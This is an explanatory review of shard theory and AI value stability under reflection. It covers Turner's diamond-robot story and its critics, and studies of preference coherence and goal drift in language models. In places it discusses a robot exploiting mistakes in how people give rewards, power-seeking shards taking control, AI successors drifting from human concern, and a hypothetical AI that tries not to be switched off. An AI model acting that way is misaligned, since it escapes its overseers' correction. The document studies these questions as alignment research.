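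Two comments under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares's 2022 critique of the story, address whether the diamond-shard would survive reflection. The first commenter suggests treating reflection as a context like any other, so the designers could set the robot to reflect and reward it whenever it concluded in favour of diamonds. The commenter left open how far maze training alone would make the diamond-shard active during reflection. The second commenter predicts that the final utility function will mainly reflect the few shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for power or for doing science. The diamond-shard might then resemble the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person plans around but doesn't count among the things that matter. Turner agrees that a shard probably has to be active during reflection, and in many other situations,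 to survive.

The robot also has to foresee what a change will do, which it can't do for much of its training. The updates that build its diamond-shard happen before it knows it is being trained. During that period, its values depend on the rewards the designers choose, and the argument about drift does not yet apply. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, but in Turner's story it is the main way the robot could stop caring about diamonds.

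The order in which the robot learns things may matter too. A commenter on Turner's story described two possible sequences:

- The robot acquires a diamond-shard and then discovers the mistakes people make when they give rewards. It exploits the mistakes and earns rewards for doing so. This strengthens a new shard that eventually outweighs the diamond-shard.
- The robot acquires a diamond-shard and starts to protect it before it discovers the mistakes. It foresees that exploiting them would change its values, so it doesn't.

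Wentworth thought the first order more likely, because steering one's own training is an advanced skill that rewards do little to encourage. Another commenter replied that the robot gets constant practice at predicting its own shards, but little information about how people decide what to reward. As in Salib's argument about self-improving AI, the outcome depends on which ability comes first, and neither commenter had an experiment to settle that question.

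Even a robot that understands its training can miss a fault in an update. One commenter imagined an update that makes the robot ignore diamonds whenever it sees a red object. If no red object appeared while the robot tested the updated copy, the copy would seem fine. The commenter called the example unrealistic but was 70% confident of finding a better one. A robot that could read its own network well enough might notice the fault without triggering it.

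Finally, another shard may favour the change. The power-seeking shard, like the diamond-shard, is active nearly everywhere, and it may favour an update that gives it more influence. Whether the robot refuses then depends on which shard is stronger at the time. Foreseeing value drift doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid it. The commenter with the red object had several times thought "don't open this webpage", expecting the page to cause value drift, and had sometimes opened it anyway.

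### What the argument promises

In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares doubts that reflection would lead to diamonds in particular. Turner clarifies in a reply that, all else equal, a robot with a strong diamond-shard at the time of the handshake "will probably equilibrate to making lots of diamonds". He reasons that a robot that chooses mainly by the number of diamonds will not adopt a utility function that it expects to produce none.

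This reasoning requires the diamond-shard to be strong, active and well informed when the robot settles its values. Under those conditions, Turner argues, the result will probably include many diamonds. He attaches no number to "probably", and he does not claim that a strong diamond-shard is sure to exist by then or that the robot's weaker values will survive.

After the handshake, the robot has a single utility function, which puts it in much the same position as the paperclip machine. It can use that function to judge further changes to itself, but it faces the same difficulties as other maximizers, including small optimization errors and bribes. Turner explains how a trained agent might arrive at a stable goal but adds little about how it would keep that goal.

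Turner would count the robot as a success even though it keeps caring about power and games. He doesn't claim that it will maximize diamonds. In a note added in December 2022, he wrote that getting an agent to settle on optimizing a single familiar quantity seems extremely hard and "anti-natural".

This fits his attitude to risk. He would much rather have a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe than a 20% chance of all of it, even though the gamble offers twice as much on average. He welcomes an agent with many shards because each extra one raises the chance that some part of the agent wants what its designers want. Wentworth was not persuaded that having more shards helps. He argued that if every shard is a slightly wrong version of what the designers meant, some actions would probably satisfy all of them and still turn out badly.

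### Values that can be fooled

Many alignment researchers fear that a powerful AI will exploit any flaw in its goal. Suppose an AI uses a program to estimate how many diamonds each plan will produce, and searches for the plan with the highest estimate. If it searches widely enough, it may find a plan that is estimated to produce a billion diamonds but actually produces none. Such a plan is an adversarial input, which is a plan or situation that gets a high rating because it triggers an error in whatever is doing the rating. The designers would need a program that made no such error on any plan the AI could come up with.

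Turner argues that a robot with a diamond-shard does not need perfect values of this kind. He compares two children. One cares about his mother's judgement of how hard he is working, so he gains if he can deceive her. The robot is meant to resemble the other, who cares about working hard and so has no use for deceiving her. Its diamond-shard influences which plans it considers, and a plan to trick that shard would not lead to diamonds. Similarly, someone who values time with friends doesn't look for the thought that would best convince him he was with them, because he expects that it would leave him daydreaming alone.

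A value can also fail badly in some situations without ruining the agent's life. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he and his wife stay at one holiday house. If he knows this and isn't already there, he can stay away and try to fix the problem. Turner thinks a robot could likewise avoid situations in which its diamond-shard would misfire.

One commenter asked how looking for adversarial inputs differs from thinking hard. The more plans a robot compares, the more likely it is that the top-rated plan ranks first because of an error, and a robot that compared every possible plan would encounter the worst errors. Turner accepts that the robot will sometimes overrate a plan by accident, but he denies that it will look for such plans, and he expects it to avoid kinds of search that it predicts will mislead it.

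His argument works for errors the robot can anticipate, so it too relies on the foresight condition. The robot has less protection from flaws it doesn't know about. A rival who studied the robot could also search for its adversarial inputs, even though the robot is reluctant to look for them itself.

### Turner's open questions

Turner ends with five open questions. The first is whether shard theory is broadly right about AI systems. The second and third are how designers can make sure that the robot forms a concept of a diamond and then a diamond-shard. Both concern early training, so he expects that researchers can study them by looking inside networks much less capable than his robot.

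Turner's fourth question is how to connect the diamond-shard to the robot's model of itself, so that other shards can't remove it. A shard might reliably make the robot walk towards diamonds but have no influence on its plans for changing its own network. The robot could then delete the shard with nothing weighing against the deletion. Turner finds this question harder and thinks answering it will probably require a better theory of how values form.

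The fifth question is whether the robot's values would survive a large change in its picture of the world. It might at first believe that it is a single robot with a body, then realise that it is running on many computers in a server farm. "Near a diamond" once meant a few steps away. It isn't obvious what the phrase means for a program spread across a building, or whether the shard for being near diamonds would still activate. The robot could lose a value just by learning a fact, without any reward or self-modification. It might not foresee the loss, because it would need to know the fact already to predict its effect. Turner expected more thought to resolve the problem. One commenter considered the fourth and fifth questions the hard ones. They do seem to matter most for reflective stability, since both concern what happens to an existing value when the robot starts to think about itself.

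The same commenter saw a "big hole in the middle" of shard theory, because it describes simple shards at the start, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and shards that negotiate with one another at the end, but barely explains how the first become the second. Turner thought the hole was smaller but still substantial. He pointed to his earlier work with Pope on how a baby learns to turn around for juice it remembers is behind it, and later to combine such habits into plans.

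He later published a rough program for a planner of this kind. It starts with no plan, considers five possible changes at a time, and accepts the first one that the diamond-shard rates as an improvement. Only one shard rates the changes, so the program doesn't show how several shards would reach agreement.

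## A person with conflicting values

Shard theorists take their main evidence from people, and people rarely have just one goal to protect. In his 2022 critique of Turner's diamond story, Soares describes someone who greatly enjoys attacking an outgroup, such as a rival political camp, but feels slightly uneasy about it. We could not predict from the strength of the two feelings which one she would keep after thinking hard about what she valued. She might dismiss the unease as squeamishness, or decide that the enjoyment was a vice and try to give it up.

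Soares's other example is about caring for strangers. Hardly anyone could bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could resolve it by concluding either that she should care about people even when they are out of sight, or that she should care no more about people in front of her than about people in an abstract scenario.

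Soares thinks a trained AI would face the same problem with more at stake. Training the robot on tasks hard enough that it learns to think would also reward goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. When the robot reflected, these goals would conflict with one another and with its interest in diamonds, and the result would depend heavily on how it settled the conflicts. Soares found no argument in Turner's story that it would settle them in favour of diamonds.

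### Why a loud value might lose

Turner's argument about a strong diamond-shard doesn't settle the outgroup case, where the stronger value may be the one that disappears, so he answered that case separately. He counts a value's loudness as some evidence that a person will endorse it, because people are more likely to endorse something they enjoy and do often, though exceptions are easy to find. But a shard also has to be active in many situations, including reflection. The woman may strongly enjoy attacking the outgroup during an argument but feel almost none of that enjoyment when she sits at home wondering what sort of person to be. Her kindness and empathy are active then, and the attacks directly harm what she cares about when she is being kind, so she can plan around the enjoyment and eventually get rid of it.

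The loss would therefore have an understandable cause. Turner concludes that direct conflict with other powerful shards can remove a shard. This is much narrower than the claim that reflection can remove anything for reasons nobody understands.

Turner also distinguishes this conflict from competition for resources. A robot with one shard for making diamonds and another for making staples needs energy and materials for both, but more staples aren't in themselves bad for the diamond-shard. The robot could divide the resources, perhaps using one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. Hostility to an outgroup is different, because an agent that is also kind can't act on the hostility without acting against the kindness. Turner expects the shards to trade in the first case, but thinks one value might be removed in the second. He still considers Soares's worry legitimate and allows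 that reflection might go some other way.

Turner gives a plausible reason why the loud value might lose, but it isn't yet enough to predict which value will lose. Someone raised among people who praised attacks on the outgroup might reflect with her hostility fully active and treat her sympathy as an unwelcome twinge. To predict the result, we would need to know which of her values are active when she reflects, and how strongly.

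In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Pope suggests that people tell one another which preferences they ought to have, and that this feedback affects which parts of their own thinking they endorse. If he is right, the values a person keeps after reflection depend partly on the people she has spent time with. People also have preferences about their preferences. Someone may want to remain a good person without wanting to remain better at programming in Python than in JavaScript. She would happily take a pill that improved her JavaScript beyond her Python, but she would refuse one that made her cruel.

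### The values that guide planning

Turner guessed that shards influence the final values roughly in proportion to their strength. The commenter on Soares's critique who compared weak shards to an urge for ice cream instead expected the few shards most closely tied to planning to determine those values almost entirely.

This would be bad news for anyone trying to build a safe AI. The commenter expected the values that make an AI safe to be relatively weak additions to the main part of its thinking. In the human case, the woman's kindness would survive because she uses it to decide how to live, and it might survive even if it rarely affected how she acted in arguments.

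Planning may not belong to particular values, though. In Pope and Turner's account, a baby's simple planning habits grow stronger because they help bring about many kinds of reward. An adult can use the same ability to organise a dinner, a charity appeal or a campaign of harassment. If any active shard can use planning, it gives no single shard an advantage, and Turner's guess looks more plausible. The commenter offered no evidence about whether this is true of people or networks, and said they would welcome a theory of which shards survive reflection.

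### Turning urges into values

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about shard theory, thinks the basic account leaves something out, because people can change their behaviour quickly in response to an argument. Someone who has given to local causes since childhood may stop after reading some utilitarian philosophy, although the basic account implies that a utilitarian shard only days old should lose to a habit formed in childhood. Someone who loves pork may give it up after seeing convincing evidence that pigs are sentient, because a rule against killing that she already accepted now applies to pigs.

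Ruthenis therefore adds a planner that looks for courses of action that would satisfy the shards as a group. The planner might be separate from the shards, a coalition of the most sophisticated ones, or something in between. Many shards are closer to reflexes than to preferences, so the planner can't simply add them up. It has to compile them, translating habits tied to particular situations into goals that can guide action anywhere.

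Some translations are straightforward. A person who likes winning and sits down to play chess will try to checkmate her opponent. Other translations have more than one reasonable answer. A person who panics when she sees a spider may treat the panic as an unwanted reflex and see a therapist, or she may decide that she dislikes spiders and avoid them. Someone raised to keep promises and tell the truth may conclude that these rules are what matters, or that they are useful shortcuts for making people happy, in which case she will break a rule whenever doing so would make people happier. Because the planner works by reasoning, a bad argument can also mislead it about what the shards favour.

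*Shard narcissism as delusion of unembededness*, a self-described speculative post, gives an everyday example. A person wants professional success, sex and a long-term relationship. They work long hours and, although they have wanted a relationship for years, go on only about one Tinder date a month. The dates mostly serve the desire for sex, which is easier to satisfy. There may be no fact about what such a person really wants. Reflection could turn them into different coherent agents depending on how it removed the inconsistencies.

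Pope describes a more cautious process, in which a person uses her existing values to examine a new one before adopting it. Suppose someone with ordinary moral views has to choose a charity, but those views don't tell her how. She considers classical utilitarianism, which gives clear answers about charities but also has implications for lying and stealing, where she already has firm views. She looks for cases in which the new theory contradicts those views. Each time she finds one, she can revise the theory, restrict it to questions like choosing a charity, or reject it. Pope thinks this is the core of moral philosophy, and he expects AI systems trained by reinforcement in complex environments to develop something similar.

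Pope also thinks it is a mistake to look for the one true version of a value. If a person asks herself ten times what fairness requires, she may get ten slightly different answers. Pope treats these as samples from a distribution, and thinks that looking for the true one is like looking for a single number that captures a whole bell curve. On this view, small differences from one day to the next do not show that her values are unstable. They would matter more if she could permanently rewrite herself, because she might lock in whichever answer she happened to reach that day.

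### Three values and two stable results

A toy case shows how much these accounts can differ. Suppose a woman enjoys mocking her political opponents (strength 5), cares about fairness (strength 3) and likes seeing her friends (strength 2). Fairness guides her planning. She has 100 free hours a month, and after reflection she will adopt a utility function that gives each value a fixed weight.

If bargaining weights each value in proportion to its strength, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the planning value dominates, fairness gets a weight of, say, 0.96, and the other two get 0.02 each.

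Suppose each value contributes its weight times the natural logarithm of the hours she spends on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. She then does best by dividing her time in proportion to the weights. Each of her two possible future selves can also score how the other divides the hours.

| Division of the 100 hours (mockery, fairness, friends) | Score by the bargained function | Score by the fairness-dominated function |
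|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 3.58 | 3.40 |
| 2, 96, 2 | 1.85 | 4.41 |

Each self would refuse a patch that would turn her into the other, because it would lower her score on her own function. The bargained self's score would fall from 3.58 to 1.85, and the fairness-dominated self's from 4.41 to 3.40. Both selves are as stable as the paperclip machine, although one spends half her free time on mockery and the other spends almost none.

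So far, the three values conflict only because her time is limited. If mocking people is also unfair in itself, Turner's account of direct conflict could produce a different result. Suppose her value for mockery is inactive while she reflects, and she removes it. If fairness and friendship then bargain in proportion to their strengths of 3 and 2, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Under the resulting utility function, she gains nothing from mockery, so she would refuse to restore that value.

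If we found that any of these women endorsed her own values after reflection, we would learn very little about who she was before. To test for continuity, we would have to compare her final weights with her original values, and that comparison needs its own standard. One possible standard is whether she kept the proportions 5 to 3 to 2. Another is whether she kept whatever she endorsed when she was calm, and by that standard the loss of her taste for mockery might count as success.

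The strengths are hard to define. The 5 might measure how tempting mockery is when an opponent is present, or how often opponents are present. The two measures would give different starting numbers, and so different bargains, for the same woman.

### Drift over many steps

In the toy case, reflection is a single event. In practice a person's values change over years, partly through choices that look harmless at the time. Turner imagines an atheist, Alice, who is dating a religious man, Rick. She would refuse to convert just to please him. But she has developed shards for making him happy, and she soon finds acceptable reasons to go to church with him: it would be respectful, the services are interesting, and she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. Each visit brings rewards that form and strengthen a religion-shard, and eventually she converts.

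Turner suggests that Alice's shards concerned with Rick lead her to a plan whose purpose stays hidden from the rest of her mind. One commenter objected that all her shards depend on the same picture of the world, so if she can foresee the conversion at all, her atheism should weigh against going to church for any reason. Another thought no hidden plan was necessary, because Alice might put together pieces that each seemed fine, such as sitting close to Rick or seeing him pleased. On Turner's account and the second commenter's, she approves every step and ends up with a value she would have refused at the start. If Turner is right, a person may fail to foresee value drift partly because some of her values favour it.

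Garrett Baker, another alignment researcher, describes a similar process in a line of AI systems. He supposes that the first system has a thousand shards, one of which happens to be exactly the concern for people that its designers wanted. It builds a successor because building tools and thinking about its own thinking have always been useful to it. Each successor's idea of caring about people differs slightly from the previous system's. After many generations, the only shards left may be those that any environment encourages, such as seeking power, building tools and becoming more intelligent. If each successor kept 95% of the previous system's concern for people (an illustrative figure), the fiftieth would have about 8% of the original.

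Baker adds that the values active during the design of a successor may not be the ones that guide ordinary life. People care a lot about fun, but when they write moral philosophy, they often describe a world with little fun in it. An AI could similarly leave out something it values when it makes one large decision about the future. It might also notice its values drifting and approve, seeing the change as moral progress, as people now see the change in attitudes to slavery. Or it might notice and be unable to stop, like an addict.

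Baker's argument depends on errors accumulating. An AI that could copy its own network exactly would lose nothing in the copying. One that tested its successors could correct some of the errors, but it would still have to care about the right things when deciding what to test for.

Seth Herd, who had published a 2018 paper on goal changes in intelligent agents, replied to Baker that Turner's diamond story was the only direct approach he knew to keeping a deep network's values stable. He thought it would probably work only for the most central goal. Nobody could say what would happen to the other goals, and even the central one might not survive much further learning or the design of successors.

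Herd's view weakens Turner's hope that an agent with many shards is more likely to keep at least one that people would want. It also leaves unclear what makes a goal central. In the toy case, mockery is the strongest value but fairness is the one that guides planning, so either could count as central under Herd's view.

Evidence from humans doesn't help much in choosing between these predictions. In the discussion of Soares's critique, one commenter asked rhetorically whether people would stop having children as they became smarter and more powerful. Another replied that richer and more educated people do have fewer children, often because they spend on themselves, keep pets or have sex with contraception. The first answered that very few people in rich countries give up pregnancy for the sake of education. The desire for children seems to weaken, but not disappear, when people gain new ways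 to satisfy the desires that used to accompany it. But cost and medicine also affect birth rates, so the trend is poor evidence about reflection.

### Whether shards end in a utility function

The toy case also assumes that reflection ends in a utility function. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked Turner whether a shard agent would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer. This could happen through a compromise among the shards, or because one shard or coalition took control. Turner replied that a wide range of shard-based minds would end up that way, but he considered this a fairly mild claim.

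In his view, an agent makes a utility function to judge its own decisions. Its shards have reason to remove conflicts that leave them all worse off. The agent would become coherent first in the situations it expected to encounter, and it wouldn't waste computing power working out what to do in strange situations it didn't expect.

Dai asked why the agent would stop there. A function that fully represented all its values would prevent conflicts even in situations nobody had foreseen, and would make it easier to merge with similar agents. He didn't claim that this was inevitable, only that it was the best guess about what advanced AI would eventually look like. He also listed ways in which the result could be dangerous:

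- The shards might choose a bad function by mistake, since individual shards need not be very intelligent.
- The function might suit the AI's values but not people's.
- Competition might force the AI to become more like a maximizer before it was ready, just as people find it hard to stop their own arms race.

Dai's second danger remains even if the agent makes no mistakes. A function can agree with all the agent's ordinary judgements and still give people's interests very little weight, because the agent's shards were never the same as theirs.

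Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that shard theorists had neglected the most interesting part of the process, in which simple habits combine into larger parts of a mind that pursue goals more and more consistently. For example, a person's separate concerns for other people's welfare can combine into a utilitarian outlook that she applies everywhere. Ngo traces this old idea to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Without an account of this process, he thought, shard theory was hardly a theory at all, and mostly restated the common view that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. Pope and Turner had estimated that most shards optimize about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo thought they were so determined to rebut the picture of AI as a rational maximizer that they ignored how rational agents could emerge from shards.

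Turner said that he was not ignoring the question but had become stuck and burned out before getting past the basics. He had also turned to experiments because he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards tied to different situations.

Participants in a later discussion, *what should we think about shard theory*, still disagreed about how long the theory would apply. One argued that it describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, but that greater intelligence and reflection will by default make them more coherent, perhaps until they are effectively maximizers. Another had once objected that a more agentic shard would eventually seize control, then found that a summary by Lawrence Chan lists this takeover among the theory's own claims. If the theory does predict a takeover, the prediction is no objection to it, but evidence of shards in a current network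 would not show which of them will take control.

### Applying tiling results before and after

Once the woman has a utility function, the theorems of Everitt et al. and Demski et al. apply to her if she also meets their other assumptions.

While a person with conflicting values is still reflecting, she has no single utility function for the tiling theorems to apply to. Suppose she can take pills that alter her values. One evening, when her concern for fairness is active, she takes a pill that weakens her taste for mockery. The next day, during a heated argument, her remaining taste for mockery is active, and she takes a pill that weakens her concern for fairness. Each version of her approved of the next, but both values were weakened. Tiling requires each agent to approve only of successors that share a given property, but her approval depends on which values are active at the time.

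A theorist might try to prove something less ambitious, such as that her concern for fairness never falls below a strength of 3. That property would tile only if she refused every change that would lower her concern below 3, including changes offered during an argument. Shard theory does not guarantee that she would refuse them all if her concern for fairness is active only in some situations.

It may also be hard to tell when the transition is over. If Turner is right that an agent becomes coherent first where it expects to act, it could behave like a maximizer in everyday life and still have no settled way to judge an unusual offer to rewrite itself. An agent can also pursue a goal effectively without constantly maximizing anything. One commenter on a related post imagined an AI that tries to maximize the number of granite spheres for one second in every five and otherwise tries not to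 be switched off. A theorem about perfect maximizers would not cover this AI, even if it made many spheres.

Even after the transition, a tiling result would apply equally to the woman who gives fairness a weight of 0.3 and the one who gives it 0.96. Designers who care which of these an AI resembles would have to influence its values before the result applies.

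## A maze-solving network and language models

Turner supervised one of the first attempts to find out whether a real network has several goals tied to different situations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner instead. Either habit would have worked well in training, because the cheese was always near that corner.

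Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork, and tried to predict which way the network would go. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps.

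The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps. This is hard to explain with a single goal that values both the cheese and the corner, and values each less the further the network has to walk. Such a goal would also make the network switch between them predictably, but if the cheese were two squares away behind a wall and 30 steps away on foot, only the 30 steps should matter. The network seems to respond to cheese that looks close, much as the baby's juice-shard responds to the sight of a pouch.

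Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers appeared wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the numbers in them with those the network produced in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

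Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find. They could make the network seek the cheese less by subtracting one pattern of activity and seek the corner more by adding another, and both changes still worked when combined. This suggests that the two goals are at least partly separate. But each pattern worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese pattern did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern did not make it avoid the corner.

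These results support shard theory's starting assumption that training a network with reward can give it several goals whose influence depends on the situation. They provide no evidence about reflection, because the network can only move in four directions or stand still, and none of these actions changes the network itself. It has no way to accept or refuse a modification that would make it pursue only the cheese.

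### How better planning could undo training

Language models can at least answer questions about their own priorities. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether this ability might eventually cause problems. Developers train language models to behave well without trying to make that behaviour survive reflection, and this approach had worked reasonably well until then. Lucassen and colleagues asked whether it would keep working until AI systems could take over alignment research, as some developers hope they will.

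Lucassen and colleagues picture an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aim at the top and its current step at the bottom. An AI's stack might read "help people", "cure this disease", "test this drug", "fix the lab software". If the AI can't fix the software, it should look for another way to test the drug. If the drug looks hopeless, it should look for another drug. They call this stepping back, and propose that an agent should do it if replanning from at least one item in the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. The agent wastes time if it steps back earlier, because it works out the same plan again, or later, because it keeps following a plan it would have dropped.

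This rule also applies to the top of the stack. Suppose training has given the AI the aim of helping people, but the AI would drop that aim if it thought about it carefully. Replanning from the top would then change what it does next, so under the rule it should reconsider the aim. Until it does, it behaves well only because it has never examined its priorities. Learning to plan better could therefore undo its training, even if nobody offers it a patch or rewards it for anything new.

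The argument requires two things, which Lucassen and colleagues treat as risk factors. The agent must step back roughly when the rule says it should, and it must have values that it would change if it examined them. The weaker part seems to be the assumption that stepping back will extend to the top of the stack. A person can find a new route to work every time a road closes without asking whether she wants the job. Lucassen and colleagues think an agent has to learn the skill in a very general form, but they concede that replanning from every level before each action would be slow and use a lot of resources.

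Lucassen and colleagues tested the first risk factor by giving GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factor neatly, with instructions to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They then cut each solution into pieces of 50 characters and asked the model, at intervals, whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes exactly where its own solution had switched. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes just before the switch, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. But the answers varied considerably with the wording of the question, and the researchers had no good way to choose a wording, so they picked one arbitrarily.

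They also had models play three slot machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150, to see how well the models changed plans as evidence came in. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst. GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did better, but none of the three was consistently ahead and none reliably settled on the best machine.

For the second risk factor, they used the card game Dominion, in which players buy cards to build a deck. They picked six cards at random and asked the model which card in each pair it would rather have, then repeated this for 50 sets of cards. Sometimes the answers formed a cycle. A model might prefer a Village to a Smithy, a Smithy to a Market, and a Market to a Village. Someone with these preferences could pay a little for each swap and end up with the card she started with. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked about removing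 it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it in all six versions of the question, including those about whether it wanted to keep the cycle. GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so.

Lucassen and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more likely to abandon an unstable value once they consider it. The result also bears on Turner's prediction that an agent will remove conflicts among its shards. But Dominion cards are tools for winning a game, so a player who notices a cycle in her preferences can correct the mistake by asking which card would help her win. Soares's outgroup case is harder, because the person has no agreed goal she could use to decide which feeling to drop. The experiment also ended once GPT-4 gave its answers, and it had no way to act on them.

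Lucassen and colleagues called their results very preliminary, and the equation and card tests compared only two models, both now several generations old. Since then, researchers have tested many more models for coherent preferences, persistent goals and willingness to revise themselves, though they have mostly tested these properties separately.

### Whether a model's preferences fit one utility function

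The theorems about self-modification assume an agent with a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models behave as if they have one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders because order can affect the answer.

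They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y*, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. The preferences are coherent to the extent that utilities fitted to some of the answers also predict the others.

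The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

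This is the best evidence that language models come close to meeting the theorems' starting assumption. It is weaker evidence against shard theory, because nearly all the questions had the same format. A person whose values change in a heated argument might also look coherent if someone questioned her only at home. Averaging over the two orders of the options can also hide sensitivity to wording. For example, a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between the outcomes, although its answers follow a strict rule.

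Stating a preference also has no consequences for a model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, added a small consequence by making 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a given number of items or twice as many. Some items were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models tended more strongly to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious. Models also preferred questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

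Preference cycles again became rarer as capability increased. But several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option, whatever it was, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for this before measuring the preferences. They also mention a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

Economists have put the same question in terms of axioms. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of six conditions that choices must meet for a utility function to describe them, including that preferences contain no cycles and that adding an irrelevant option does not change the choice between the others. The findings broadly support treating models as agents with stable, measurable preferences, but the paper also recommends further training as a direct way to give a model whatever economic preferences its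 user wants. "Stable" here means that a model's choices are consistent while its network stays the same. Someone else could certainly change such a model's preferences, and the model itself could still accept a change.

### Rankings that don't motivate

In the formal models, a utility function also determines what the agent does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that the rankings fitted to language models may lack this influence. They first repeated the standard test on seven models, asking about outcomes such as lives saved in different countries and proposals for public policy. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

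The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome in its top third for half the entries and in its bottom third for the other half. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

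| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference, although the plea for effort shows that they could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay. But they did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised consequence did affect them, at least when it resembled things that developers train models to avoid.

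If a model's ranking has no influence on its work, we should hesitate to assume that the model would act to protect that ranking. But the result doesn't settle this, because a ranking could affect what an agent chooses without affecting how hard it works. Someone may reliably choose tea over coffee and still not write a better essay for a cup of tea. An offer of self-modification is a choice, so it resembles Wang and colleagues' tests more than it resembles a competition. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns more generally that the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose depends on how researchers ask.

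The wording of a question can have a large effect on the answers of small models in particular. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the models read 40 short portraits of people and rated how much they resembled each person on a six-point scale. The researchers asked each question ten times in the same words. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every portrait, Llama-3-8B on 77.5% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B on 52.5%. Mistral-7B never changed an answer, but when the researchers altered the prompts slightly, it gave its usual answer only about a fifth of the time.

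This is a strict test, since even a move from 4 to 5 on the scale counts as a change. The models were steadier when choosing between two actions in a described situation. GLM4-9B gave the same answer every time, and Llama-3-8B varied on 29.3% of the questions. But Llama-3-8B also tended to pick the second option, whatever it was. When Du and colleagues swapped the order of the two actions, it kept its original choice of action only 36% of the time.

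A model that answers differently when nothing in its situation has changed is merely inconsistent, so not every change of answer is the effect of a shard. A preference for whichever option is listed second is more regular, but it isn't a value in any useful sense. The problem is more basic for tiling theory, because if a model's answer depends on the order of the options, its approval of a successor may depend on whether the experimenter lists the successor first or second.

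### Goals over a long task

An agent might also lose track of its goal during a single task, without any change to its network. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. The opening instructions told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, including complaints from employees and investors about the fund's strategy, but nobody told it to change its goal.

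Arike and colleagues measured the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal, both with and without this pressure. The drift score was the drop in that share, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. Models told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. All four models drifted less when the instructions added that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal". The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

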